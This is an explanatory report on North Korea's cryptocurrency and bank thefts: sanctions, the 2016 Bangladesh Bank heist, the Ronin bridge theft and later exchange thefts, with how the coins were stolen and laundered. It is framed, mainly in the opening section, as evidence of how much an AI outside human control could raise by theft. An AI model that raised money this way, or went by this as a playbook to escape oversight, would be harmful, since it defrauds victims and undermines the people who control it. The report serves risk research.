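# North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts and what they show about how much an outlaw AI could raise

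## Sanctions on North Korea and how cryptocurrency moves

North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The United Nations and the United States responded to its weapons programmes with sanctions, which are legal orders that forbid others to pay, bank or trade with a state, firm or person. These sanctions now cut the country off from most of the world's banking system. Hackers working for its government have stolen billions of dollars, at first from banks and later mostly from companies that hold cryptocurrency, a form of digital money that people can send to one another without a bank. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that tracks breaches of the UN rules, counted at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency thefts in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025 in its report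 *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Most of the 2025 total was stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in a single theft that February.

AI risk researchers study this history because it is the largest record of a sanctioned actor raising money mainly through computers. An AI outside human control would start from something like North Korea's position, because it would have no legal standing and governments would presumably tell banks and firms not to serve it.

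### What the sanctions forbid

The Security Council sets the main UN rules, and its decisions bind every member state. Until 2016, its financial rules applied only where there was a link to North Korea's weapons programmes, so a bank that saw no such link could keep a North Korean customer. Resolution 1718, of 2006, required states to freeze the assets of people and firms that the Council had listed for their part in the programmes. Resolution 1874, of 2009, asked states to refuse financial services that could help the programmes, and resolution 2094, of 2013, required them to do so.

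Resolution 2270, which the Council adopted in March 2016 after a fourth nuclear test, dropped the condition for ties between banks. Its full text, in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016), gave states 90 days to close North Korean bank branches on their soil and to end their own banks' correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, which are standing arrangements for one bank to make payments for another. It required states to act against foreign banks' offices and accounts inside North Korea, and against credit and insurance for trade with it, only where the service could contribute to the weapons programmes or other banned activity. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)*, adopted that November, removed this condition too and banned such dealings unless the Council's sanctions committee allowed them,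 for instance for humanitarian aid.

Bans on exports and on overseas labour grew alongside. The two 2016 texts and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, with short summaries of the resolutions between them from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and the monitoring team, give this sequence:

| Resolution | Exports under ban | Labour, investment and fuel |
|---|---|---|
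| 2270 (March 2016) | Coal and iron, with an exemption for "livelihood" trade; gold, titanium, vanadium, rare earths | Ban on supplying aviation fuel |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Coal above about $401 million or 7.5 million tonnes a year; copper, nickel, silver, zinc, statues | Call for vigilance over workers abroad |
| 2371 (August 2017) | All coal and iron; seafood | Ban on new joint ventures |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Textiles | Ban on new work permits and on all joint ventures; first limits on oil |
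| 2397 (December 2017) | Food, machinery, electrical equipment, timber, ships | Return of workers within 24 months; yearly caps of 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 of refined products |

The British ambassador, Matthew Rycroft, put the loss from the coal cap alone at a quarter of North Korea's foreign income in the United Nations' *Security Council Strengthens Sanctions on Democratic Republic of Korea* (2016). Eight months later, the Council replaced the cap with a complete ban. The lawyers Rathbone and Jeydel, in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*, could recall no comparable recent effort to cut a country off from nearly all trade and investment.

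The theft from Bangladesh's central bank took place in February 2016, a month before resolution 2270, so the later bans cannot explain why North Korea began to steal. They can explain why stolen money came to matter more to the state.

Enforcement has also weakened. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2025), as of November 2025 China and Russia wanted the sanctions eased and had repeatedly blocked Council responses to missile launches, and the UN's panel of experts had lapsed after a Russian veto. The resolutions are still in force because any permanent member could veto their repeal.

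### How a few banks can shut a country out

A UN resolution has effect only where someone carries it out. In finance, a small number of large banks do much of that work because of how money crosses borders. *Payments without borders*, a Bank for International Settlements study, describes the usual route as a chain of banks that pass funds from payer to payee.

For example, an importer in Dubai might owe a Vietnamese mill $1 million. Neither firm's bank has an account at the US central bank, so each bank keeps a dollar account with a correspondent bank in New York. The importer's bank tells its correspondent to deduct $1 million from its account and pay it to the correspondent of the mill's bank. The second correspondent credits the mill's bank, which then credits the mill. The money is briefly on the books of two banks under US law, even though neither firm does any business in the United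 States.

This arrangement took its modern form around 1970. Schenk (2026), in *The Dollar's Dominance*, describes how a growing London market in offshore dollars overwhelmed the New York correspondent banks with payments, until the New York Clearing House introduced a computerised clearing system, CHIPS. CHIPS still handles a large share of cross-border dollar payments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Oversight of Key Financial Market Infrastructures*.

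Washington can therefore exclude a country from most dollar trade by giving orders to its own banks. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) did so in November 2016. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Finalizes Action to Further Restrict North Korea's Access* acknowledged that no North Korean bank held an account with a US bank by then, and that existing law already barred most dealings with North Korean banks. But payments could still reach US banks indirectly. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Against North Korea* (2016) reported that North Korean front companies had started payments at foreign banks that then passed through correspondent accounts in the United States and Europe. The rule forbade US banks to process a payment for a foreign bank's account if a North Korean financial institution was involved, and required them to check for such involvement.

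The next step put the foreign banks themselves at risk. In September 2017 President Trump signed an order allowing the Treasury to cut off any foreign bank that knowingly handled significant trade with North Korea. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told such banks that they could do business with the United States or with North Korea, "but not both" (White House, 2017). That November FinCEN (2017) used an older anti-money-laundering power to bar US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for the Bank of Dandong, based in a Chinese city on the North Korean border. For almost any bank, access to US banks is worth far more than North Korean business, so a compliance officer in Hanoi or Dubai has good reason to turn away a suspicious customer without waiting for an order.

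North Korea can get around banking sanctions when a bank does not know whom it is serving. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder the proceeds of thefts and of remote computer work. But false names, front companies and helpers cost money, and accounts are still closed without warning. When Western payment platforms shut accounts that North Korean computer workers used for their wages, some tried to move their money into cryptocurrency, which they seem to have considered more convenient and less risky.

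Cryptocurrency appeals to North Korea because an asset freeze needs someone who holds the asset and will obey the order, and for much cryptocurrency there is no such person. Resolution 2270 already extends the freeze to "assets of every kind, whether tangible or intangible", which is broad enough to cover digital coins. In the UK government's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the eleven governments say that UN-listed North Korean bodies use cyber operations to evade that freeze.

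### Following one payment

Suppose a trading firm owes a supplier 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. To pay, the firm needs a private key but no account with anybody. The key is a secret number, chosen at random from about 10<sup>77</sup> possibilities, that authorises payments from one address, which serves as an account number. To create the address, software multiplies a fixed point *G* on a mathematical curve by the private key *k* to produce a public key, *K* = *kG*, and then shortens *K*. Computing *K* from *k* takes a fraction of a second, but no published method can recover *k* from *K* in a practical time on existing computers.

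To make a payment, the firm uses software that combines the private key with the payment details to produce a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature against the public key without learning the private key. Whoever holds the private key controls the coins, even if someone else legally owns them.

A wallet stores the keys used to spend coins; the coins themselves exist only as entries on the network's ledger. A firm that makes payments all day keeps some keys in a hot wallet, on machines connected to the internet. A careful firm keeps most of its money under keys in a cold wallet, which is offline. It may also use a multisignature wallet, which requires a set number of key holders, say three out of five, to approve each payment, so a thief can't move the money with one stolen key. This protection fails if the key holders' screens show one transaction while they sign another.

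The firm's software sends the signed payment to thousands of computers, each of which keeps a copy of the same ledger, the blockchain. They check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough ether. Operators called validators then bundle valid payments into a block. Each block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry would break every later link. The payment appears within seconds, and participants treat it as permanent after about 15 minutes. Anyone with a browser can see that 10 ether moved from one address to another, and when, but the ledger does not record who controls either address.

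The supplier would rather have dollars, and can get something close by swapping the ether for stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to a currency. A company issues the tokens and promises to redeem them, usually one for one. The supplier can make the swap on a decentralised exchange, which is software on the blockchain that trades one token for another without a company holding the customer's funds. Many of these exchanges keep a pool of each token and set the price by holding the product of the two quantities constant. A pool of 1,000 ether and 3 million dollar tokens, for example, implies a price of $3,000 per ether. If the supplier adds 10 ether, it gets about 29,700 tokens, close to the $30,000 the ether was worth. If someone instead adds 500 ether, they get 1 million tokens for coins nominally worth $1.5 million. Neither seller has to prove their identity, but a seller who needs to move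 a large amount quickly gets a worse price.

The supplier may want the tokens on a different blockchain, where fees are lower. The two blockchains have no direct connection, so the supplier uses a bridge, a service that moves value between blockchains. Many bridges lock the tokens at an address on the first chain and issue matching ones on the second. All users' locked tokens are then held in one place, which makes the bridge an obvious target for thieves.

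Finally, the supplier sends the tokens to an ordinary exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for customers. The exchange keeps the deposit in wallets whose keys it controls and records what it owes the supplier in its own books. Large exchanges hold billions of dollars for their customers this way. When the supplier sells the tokens and asks for dollars, the exchange sends them through a bank, which brings the payment back into the correspondent banking system. Regulated exchanges therefore check their customers' identities. Resolution 2371 counts any company that does the work of a bank as a financial institution, which plausibly brings exchanges under the UN rules too.

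### Why theft is final, and where money can still be stopped

Suppose a thief copies the trading firm's private key and sends its ether elsewhere. The signature is valid because it was made with the firm's key, and validators check only that the signature is valid and the balance is sufficient. The firm cannot recall the payment or ask a bank to do so. It could recover the money only from whoever controls the new address, or by persuading the network's participants to rewrite the ledger. Ethereum's users agreed to a rewrite in 2016, after a theft from an investment fund called The DAO, but a dissenting minority kept the old ledger running as a separate currency. Some newer networks give a small council emergency powers over their software, but a victim on Bitcoin or Ethereum cannot count on any such intervention.

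A thief cannot hide the transfer, because it and every later movement of the coins are recorded on a public blockchain, where investigators can follow them years afterwards. Investigators mostly learn who controls an address when the coins reach a business that checks its customers' identities. To slow them down, thieves split the coins, swap them for others, send them across bridges to other blockchains and run them through mixers, which pool many users' coins so that deposits and withdrawals are hard to match. Even when investigators can trace the coins, this does a thief little harm until the coins reach someone who can refuse them.

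Stablecoin issuers have the most direct power to do that. The software behind the largest stablecoins lets the issuer block an address so that the tokens there cannot move. PayPal, which issues PYUSD, told the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that it looks for its tokens at addresses linked to crime in other currencies, and that it can freeze holdings on its own initiative or when police ask. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so a thief has good reason to swap stolen stablecoins for one of them immediately. North Korean officials have still used stablecoins in deals over military equipment and copper, according to the monitoring team. Presumably their trading partners wanted something close to dollars, and the tokens are at risk of being frozen only once someone has connected the address to North Korea.

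An exchange can likewise lock a customer's account when suspect coins arrive, although the team also describes offshore exchanges that do few checks on their customers. Even patchy controls slow down laundering. The team reported that North Korean computer workers who converted wages into stablecoins were probably keeping to a few thousand dollars a day because they thought larger amounts were risky. That limit is workable for laundering a salary but far too low for laundering a stolen billion dollars.

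A correspondent bank can examine a payment and refuse it before any money moves, but a stablecoin issuer or an exchange usually learns of a theft after the coins are gone. It then has to find the right address and block it before the thief signs the next transfer, which may take only seconds.

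## The 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft and the turn to cryptocurrency

On 4 February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out about $951 million of Bangladesh's dollar reserves. US prosecutors blame units of North Korea's military intelligence agency. The New York Fed paid $101 million before stopping the rest. A Sri Lankan bank sent back $20 million of that, and the other $81 million went to Manila, where most of it vanished through casinos.

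### Forging an order

Banks send each other payment instructions over SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication), a messaging network that holds no money. When Bangladesh Bank wants to pay a foreign contractor, its staff write a message on a terminal in Dhaka. The New York Fed receives the message, deducts the sum from Bangladesh Bank's account and passes the payment through a chain of correspondent banks. The network can confirm that the message came from Bangladesh Bank's system, but not that an employee wrote it. The hackers could therefore send instructions from that system without breaking into SWIFT's network or the Fed.

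The hackers prepared for more than a year. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018), dates their first online research into Bangladeshi banks to October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they emailed sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant and linking to a supposed résumé. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the hackers had installed a backdoor, a program that let them return at will, and had disguised its traffic as ordinary encrypted communication.

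The hackers moved onto the bank's SWIFT system only on 29 January 2016, six days before the theft. One of their login attempts used the name of a South American currency exchange, which had no account on the system. Shields thought this was a mistake by people running several break-ins at once.

The hackers also had to keep the staff from noticing. Many banks print each SWIFT message or save it as a document, and keep a second record in a database. The hackers' software interfered with both.

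### Why the Fed paid five orders and stopped thirty

Bangladesh's weekend falls on Friday and Saturday. Orders sent from Dhaka on a Thursday evening reach New York on Thursday morning, when the Fed is open but the people in Dhaka who could say the orders were fake have gone home. In the Philippines, where most of the money was to go, banks were also closed on Monday 8 February for the Chinese New Year, so Bangladesh Bank and the bank receiving its money would not both be open until Tuesday.

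Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), from its lawsuit against the receiving bank, Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), gives the fullest account of the next few days. It is the plaintiff's version, and RCBC disputes that it is liable. According to the complaint, the hackers logged in at 8:36 p.m. and sent 36 orders over the next two hours. Thirty-five of them omitted the correspondent bank that was to pass the money on, and the Fed rejected those. The hackers added the missing details and resent 34, apparently forgetting one. The Fed paid four of them, worth $81 million, within 36 minutes around midnight, Dhaka time.

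Only one order was complete from the start, a $20 million payment to a "Shalika Fundation" in Sri Lanka. Staff at the receiving bank, Pan Asia Banking Corporation, noticed the misspelling and the unusual size of the payment and returned the money.

The Fed did not pay the remaining 30 orders, worth about $850 million. The usual explanation is that RCBC's branch happened to be on Jupiter Street in Manila's business district, and "Jupiter" was also a shipping name on the US sanctions list for Iran, so the Fed's screening held the orders for manual review. This may be only part of the explanation, because Bangladesh Bank later gave Jupiter Street as the address of a payee whose $25 million had gone through.

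The Fed sent urgent queries to Dhaka, but the hackers had disabled the SWIFT printer there. Staff saw the messages only after restarting the printer, according to the BBC's *The Lazarus heist*.

### Manila

In May 2015, someone had opened five US dollar accounts at RCBC's Jupiter Street branch with $500 in each, using false driving licences for customers who did not exist. RCBC's welcome letters to four of the five came back undelivered, and Bangladesh Bank alleges that RCBC's staff did nothing about it. The accounts sat unused for almost nine months.

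The $81 million arrived in four accounts at RCBC, a bank in Manila, on Friday 5 February, and by mid-afternoon $22.7 million had moved on. An operations manager at the bank found the deposits suspicious and alerted colleagues, who put a hold on the accounts at about 7 p.m. The branch manager vouched for the customers as wealthy casino clients, and a senior executive had the hold lifted less than an hour after it began. About $58 million was still in the accounts, so lifting the hold mattered more than anything else that happened in Manila.

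On Monday evening Bangladesh Bank sent messages asking RCBC to stop three of the payments, but RCBC was logged off SWIFT and did not read them until 9:11 on Tuesday morning. By 11:37 the four accounts were almost empty. RCBC froze the remaining $68,000 that afternoon, but it did not freeze the other accounts at the bank that had just received most of the money.

RCBC officials told a Philippine Senate inquiry that bank secrecy law kept them from answering questions about the accounts. RCBC's president resigned and maintained his innocence. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC one billion pesos, about $20 million, none of which went to Bangladesh.

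A money-transfer company changed most of the dollars into pesos and split the money three ways. About $29 million bought chips at the Solaire casino for a group of gamblers led by two Chinese junket operators, who bring high-spending players to casinos. Another $21 million went to a company that ran a second casino. The transfer company's owners testified that they handed over the rest, about $31 million, in cash, but the witnesses disagreed about who received it and the amount.

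Casinos suited the purpose because Philippine anti-money-laundering law did not yet cover them. Stolen money that is gambled and then cashed out looks like winnings. The group played for about five weeks before Solaire confiscated its remaining chips, worth a little over $2 million.

One of the casino operators gave back $15 million. That left $66 million, about 7% of what the hackers had ordered the Fed to pay. North Korea's share must have been smaller, because the helpers took fees and the gamblers presumably lost some of the money. Bangladesh Bank believes the money went on to Macau, Hong Kong or elsewhere in China, but its complaint offers little direct evidence of this.

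### Ten years in court

Bangladesh Bank first sued in a federal court in New York in January 2019. It filed a new case in the state's courts in May 2020, according to InsiderPH's *RCBC appeal denied*. RCBC argued that a New York court should not try a Philippine bank, but Judge Andrea Masley rejected that argument in January 2023. The legal news site JD Supra grouped the ruling with several others that let plaintiffs sue foreign banks in New York because of their correspondent accounts there. In RCBC's case, those accounts had carried the stolen money out of the country.

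An appeals court dismissed three of the claims in February 2024 but let the case continue (Inquirer, *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist*, 2024). Masley was still deciding motions in the New York Supreme Court in April 2026 (*Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, 2026).

Bangladesh's own courts have moved no faster. In September 2025 a Dhaka court ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC, but the head of the police's investigation department clarified the same day that the money had not yet been seized (bdnews24.com, *Reserve theft*, 2025). The investigators in the criminal case have not filed their report. In August 2026 the court set them a new deadline (BSS, *Probe report in BB reserve heist case on Sept 14*, 2026), and by late November it had granted the hundredth postponement (bdnews24.com, in Bangla, 2026).

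### From SWIFT terminals to private keys

To rob a bank this way, thieves have to get the payment past the other banks that handle it and into an account opened in advance, at a bank whose staff may ask about it. Thieves who steal cryptocurrency can wait until they have the coins before finding such an account.

US charging documents show the hackers learning this. Shields's complaint of June 2018 named one defendant, the programmer Park Jin Hyok, and dealt mainly with Bangladesh Bank, other banks, the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the WannaCry ransomware. It mentioned virtual currency exchanges only in a list of other targets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), which prosecutors unsealed in February 2021, added Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il and charged all three men with a single conspiracy against both banks and cryptocurrency companies.

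The hackers used nearly the same method for both kinds of theft. They sent an employee a deceptive message, installed malicious software and worked their way through the network. At a bank they looked for the computer that sent SWIFT messages, and at a cryptocurrency company for one that gave access to the private keys. To receive money stolen from a bank, they needed accounts at other banks, such as the five accounts in Manila, while stolen coins went straight to wallets they controlled.

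Extortion seems to have come before the theft of coins. In June 2017 the hackers published the customer records of a South Korean exchange after it refused to pay a ransom of about $16 million in cryptocurrency. An online casino in Central America paid them $2.3 million that October. In December they stole $75 million from a Slovenian cryptocurrency-mining company, eleven days after one of them emailed an employee a link to malicious software. That was more than the thieves and their helpers kept from Bangladesh Bank after a year inside its network. Eleven days was unusually quick; at an Indonesian exchange in 2018, about six months passed between the first emails and the theft.

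Weak evidence suggests that the same people targeted both banks and cryptocurrency. According to the indictment, in January and February 2019 "Kim Il or another hacker" discussed bank accounts that could receive money from a Maltese bank. That April, "Kim Il or another hacker" invented employees for a fake cryptocurrency trading program. Because both passages include "or another hacker", they could be describing two different people.

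There is also some evidence for the group as a whole. In *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, says that the unit behind the Bangladesh theft later split into several arms. One of them is TraderTraitor, which the FBI blames for the Bybit and Binance thefts.

### Did the bank route close?

A common explanation for the change is that banks shut the hackers out. Banks did improve their defences. SWIFT drew up mandatory security controls for its members and made them report on their compliance from the end of 2017. The Philippine Congress extended the law against money laundering to casinos the same year. But the indictment includes several bank thefts from after the first of these changes:

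| Date | Victim | Amount transferred or withdrawn | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | A Vietnamese bank | About €2 million | Slovenia, Bulgaria |
| February 2016 | Bangladesh Bank | $101 million | Philippines, Sri Lanka |
| July 2016 | An African bank | $104.1 million | Taiwan, Thailand, Cambodia |
| October 2017 | Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan | $60.1 million | Sri Lanka, Cambodia, United States |
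| January 2018 | Bancomext, a Mexican state bank | $110 million | South Korea |
| October 2018 | BankIslami, Pakistan | $6.1 million | Cash machines |
| February 2019 | A Maltese bank | $6.4 million and €7.1 million | Hong Kong, Britain, United States, Czech Republic |

The largest transfer in the table came in January 2018, a month after the Slovenian theft. The hackers could clearly still get into banks and send convincing orders, but it is much less clear that they could keep the money. The table's figures show how much left the victims' accounts, so the Bangladesh figure includes the $20 million that came back from Sri Lanka. Shields wrote that staff at some other banks had caught the intruders before any money moved, or had eventually reversed the transfers.

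The hackers could avoid using a receiving bank by stealing through cash machines. Their software approved false withdrawal requests, and accomplices collected the notes. This method needed many people relative to the amount stolen. *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, describes how a Canadian-American launderer, Ghaleb Alaumary, organised crews in the United States and Canada to launder money stolen from BankIslami and an Indian bank. He also helped to launder money from the Maltese theft, and agreed to plead guilty.

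The Maltese theft is the last bank theft in the indictment, although the charges run to December 2020. Between 2018 and 2020 the hackers built at least nine fake cryptocurrency programs, and in August 2020 they used one to steal $11.8 million in coins from a New York financial company. An indictment doesn't list every crime, so they may have robbed other banks after 2019. But the pattern fits hackers who could still break into banks and had found that they made more money for the same effort by robbing cryptocurrency companies.

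## The Ronin theft and the other exchange and bridge thefts of 2017 to 2024

On 23 March 2022, hackers took about $620 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, the blockchain behind the online game Axie Infinity. This was more than seven times what the Bangladesh Bank thieves had sent to Manila, and the hackers needed no bank accounts to receive it. Three weeks later, the FBI blamed the Lazarus Group and APT38, a security industry label for North Korean hackers who specialise in stealing money (UPI, 2022).

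Sky Mavis, a Vietnamese company, launched Axie Infinity in 2018. Players collect digital creatures, battle each other and can exchange their winnings for real money. Fortune (2022) called the game an economic lifeline for millions of people in Southeast Asia, and it peaked at 2.7 million daily players in November 2021. Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, which would have made a game of many small payments expensive, so Sky Mavis ran the game on its own blockchain, Ronin. Players moved money in and out of Ronin over a bridge.

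### What the validators signed for

The bridge locked players' ether and dollar stablecoins on Ethereum and issued matching tokens on Ronin. Nine computers called validators confirmed transfers between the two blockchains. When a player sent ether to the bridge, each validator checked that the deposit had arrived and signed a message to confirm it. Once five had signed, the player received the tokens. To withdraw, the player gave up tokens on Ronin and the validators signed again. The bridge's software on Ethereum released the coins after counting five valid signatures.

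That software could not check Ronin's records, so the signatures were its only evidence that a player had given up tokens. Anyone who could produce five of them could invent a withdrawal, and the software would pay it. The hackers did this twice and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin. The coins were worth about $540 million that day. The FBI's figure is higher because the price of ether rose over the following week.

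Ronin had only nine validators, while Ethereum, as the cryptocurrency writer Molly White pointed out, had thousands of computers doing the equivalent job. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), which Sky Mavis published on the day it discovered the theft, explained that the company had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. With a threshold of eight, two slow machines would have delayed every withdrawal.

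### How one break-in produced five signatures

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself, so hackers who got into its network could control all four without separate break-ins. They needed one more to reach the required five.

In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more players than its systems could handle, so it asked the Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran another of the validators, to help process transactions without charging fees. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission, according to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022). Three months later the hackers used one of Sky Mavis's servers to obtain the DAO's signature.

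A rough calculation shows how much protection this removed. If hackers had a one in ten chance of breaking into any one organisation, and nine unconnected organisations each ran one validator, the chance of the hackers getting at least five validators would have been about one in 1,100. On Ronin, breaking into Sky Mavis alone was enough, so the chance would have been one in ten.

Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight signatures as soon as it found the theft. This alone would not have fixed the problem, because a thief could still have obtained five of the eight through the company's network. The company also replaced its validators and began to recruit new ones. It had eleven by late April and aimed for more than 100 in the long run.

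The hackers got into the network by deceiving one employee. Sky Mavis said only that staff were under constant attack on social media and that the employee had since left. The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world's most popular crypto game* gave a fuller account, citing two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the case. People claiming to represent a fake company approached Sky Mavis staff, partly through LinkedIn, and encouraged them to apply for jobs. After several interviews, a senior engineer received a very generous offer as a PDF, and opening it let spyware into the company's systems. Sky Mavis declined to comment, but the account closely resembles later cases for which investigators have published more evidence.

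### Six days without an alarm

Nobody noticed the theft until 29 March. The forged withdrawals had valid signatures, so they produced no errors. Both transactions were visible on Ethereum's public ledger, but Sky Mavis had no system for tracking large outflows from the bridge. Players could still use their tokens on Ronin, although most of the ether backing those tokens was gone. Sky Mavis found the theft when it investigated a complaint from a user who had tried and failed to withdraw 5,000 ether, worth about $17 million.

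The delay probably made little difference to the ether. Most of it was still in the hackers' first wallet when Sky Mavis announced the loss, but nobody could have frozen it there. An earlier warning would have helped more with the USDC, which the hackers had six days to swap for something else.

Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors led by the exchange Binance, added its own money and promised to repay users in full. It reopened the bridge on 28 June and began requiring a person to approve very large withdrawals. By then the hackers had sent most of the ether through the mixer Tornado Cash, and US officials later recovered only a small part of the total.

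### The other thefts

UN investigators were looking into 97 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and early 2024, according to SC Media's *UN report exposes North Korean cyberattacks, crypto laundering spree*. The table below covers some of the largest, and some smaller ones that show how the targets changed.

The early entries in the table come mostly from the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions until 2024. In August 2019 it reported that North Korean hackers had attacked one South Korean exchange, Bithumb, at least four times. Its evidence included tools and code similar to those in earlier attacks on security and defence targets. Governments made most of the later attributions. The *Joint Statement on Cryptocurrency Thefts by the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), issued by the United States, Japan and South Korea, blamed North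 Korea for the DMM Bitcoin and Upbit thefts. Only the United States and South Korea blamed it for the WazirX and Radiant Capital thefts, based on analysis by private companies. The Atomic Wallet attribution comes from TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, as reported in *North Korean cybercriminals have already stolen $200 million in crypto hacks* (Schwartz, 2023).

A dash means that the attribution does not explain how the thieves got the coins.

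| Date | Victim | Value at the time | Weak point | Who blames North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February and July 2017 | Bithumb, South Korean exchange | About $7 million each time | Hot wallet | UN Panel of Experts |
| April and December 2017 | Youbit, South Korean exchange | $4.8 million, then 17% of its assets | Hot wallet | UN Panel of Experts |
| December 2017 | Slovenian mining company | $75 million | Employee sent a link to malicious software | US prosecutors |
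| January 2018 | Coincheck, Japanese exchange | About $530 million | Hot wallet | **Disputed:** private researchers, cited by the UN panel |
| June 2018 and March 2019 | Bithumb | $31 million, then $20 million | — | UN Panel of Experts |
| November 2019 | Upbit, South Korean exchange | $50 million | — | United States, Japan, South Korea |
| March 2022 | Ronin, bridge | About $540 million (the FBI's later figure is $620 million) | Five of nine validators' signatures | FBI |
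| June 2022 | Harmony, bridge | $100 million | A handful of private keys | FBI |
| June 2023 | Atomic Wallet, software for users' own wallets | About $100 million | Probably phishing or a supplier | TRM Labs |
| February 2024 | PlayDapp, gaming platform | $290 million | — | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |
| May 2024 | DMM Bitcoin, Japanese exchange | $308 million | Wallet supplier | FBI, Japanese police |
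| July 2024 | WazirX, Indian exchange | $235 million | Staff signed a disguised transaction | United States, South Korea |
| October 2024 | Radiant Capital, lending service | $50 million | — | United States, South Korea |

Coincheck is the largest theft whose attribution to North Korea is doubtful. In March 2019 the UN panel cited private research that blamed North Korean hackers for breaking into at least five Asian exchanges and taking $571 million, as CyberScoop reported. Coincheck accounted for more than 90% of that sum, so if someone else robbed it, the North Korean total in that count falls to about $40 million.

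Three months later the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported that investigators had found two malicious programs, Mokes and Netwire, on Coincheck employees' computers. The case for a Russian link was that Russian hackers had used both programs before, according to The Next Web's *Russians (not North Koreans) thought to be behind $530M Coincheck hack* (2019). This is weak evidence, because criminals copy and sell malicious software. The American expert whom the Asahi quoted said only that Russia and Eastern Europe "may be related" to the attackers, according to The Block's *CoinCheck hack shows possible link to Russian cyber-group* (2019). Shared tools are also part of the case against North Korea in several of the early thefts, so the same weakness is a reason for caution about those attributions.

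### From hot wallets to bridges and back to exchanges

The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026) divides the thefts into phases by target: exchanges' hot wallets from 2017 to 2019, bridges and other blockchain-based financial services from 2020 to 2023, and then the suppliers that exchanges rely on. According to the report, the hackers moved to bridges because exchanges had improved their security, while bridges held billions of dollars, often with minimal protection. At both the Ronin and Harmony bridges, a few keys controlled all the coins.

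The phases describe the biggest thefts better than the hackers' activity as a whole. Attacks on exchanges never stopped. The same report lists Poloniex, HTX and CoinEx, which all lost money in late 2023, among the victims of TraderTraitor, the group it also blames for Ronin. The monitoring team's list for 2024 included nine exchanges, which together lost about $737 million, or 62% of that year's total. It also included several lending services and other blockchain projects, so the hackers had not abandoned those targets either.

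The hackers returned to exchanges with a better way of robbing them. To take more than a hot wallet held, they had to get approval for a payment from the cold wallet. Many exchanges buy wallet software from outside companies, or pay them to hold some of the keys, as an extra safeguard. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, breaking into such a supplier can let hackers get around the exchange's transaction limits and extra login checks.

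DMM Bitcoin's supplier was Ginco, a Japanese company. According to the FBI and Japanese police, cited in SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024), a hacker posing as a recruiter contacted a Ginco employee on LinkedIn in March 2024 and sent a job test that contained malicious code. Two months later the hackers used their access to Ginco's network to alter payment requests from DMM and send 4,502.9 bitcoin to their own wallets. In December DMM announced that it would close.

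Payments from WazirX's multisignature wallet needed four approvals, three from its own staff and the fourth from Liminal, a company that helped look after its coins. In July 2024 the staff were moving money from the cold wallet to the hot wallet. The hackers altered the request, apparently so that the signatures approved a change to the wallet's software instead of the transfer. The new software let the hackers send the coins to themselves.

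Investigators found no evidence that hackers had infected the three WazirX devices. The monitoring team names Liminal among the suppliers that the hackers compromised, but Liminal has disputed WazirX's accusations. Outside researchers can only speculate about how the hackers changed the request. WazirX lost 45% of its users' assets, while the December 2017 theft that forced Youbit to close took 17% of that exchange's assets.

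Ronin's validators signed automatically, and the hackers could gain control of enough of them because one company had access to five. Many people concluded that keys should be spread among more independent holders. Doing so makes that kind of theft harder, but it helps much less when every holder relies on the same false information about the payment, as happened at WazirX. Each signer there could have kept their key safe and still have approved the theft.

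### A few thefts make up most of each year

By mid-August 2023, TRM Labs had counted 30 North Korean thefts that year, totaling about $200 million. Half of that came from the Atomic Wallet theft, in which the thieves emptied more than 4,100 addresses. The other 29 thefts averaged about $3.4 million.

TRM Labs estimated that North Korea's takings for 2023 so far were around 75% below those of 2022. It linked the wider fall in cryptocurrency theft largely to lower coin prices, but the Ronin theft alone could explain most of the drop in North Korea's takings. The percentage implies that North Korea took roughly $800 million in 2022. Without Ronin, the total would have been about $180 million, slightly less than the hackers had already taken in 2023.

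The monitoring team's list for 2024 contains 31 thefts worth $1.19 billion. The team believes the true total may be higher because it left out cases it could not attribute with confidence. The three largest thefts, from DMM Bitcoin, PlayDapp and WazirX, make up 70% of the listed total. The median theft was worth $5 million.

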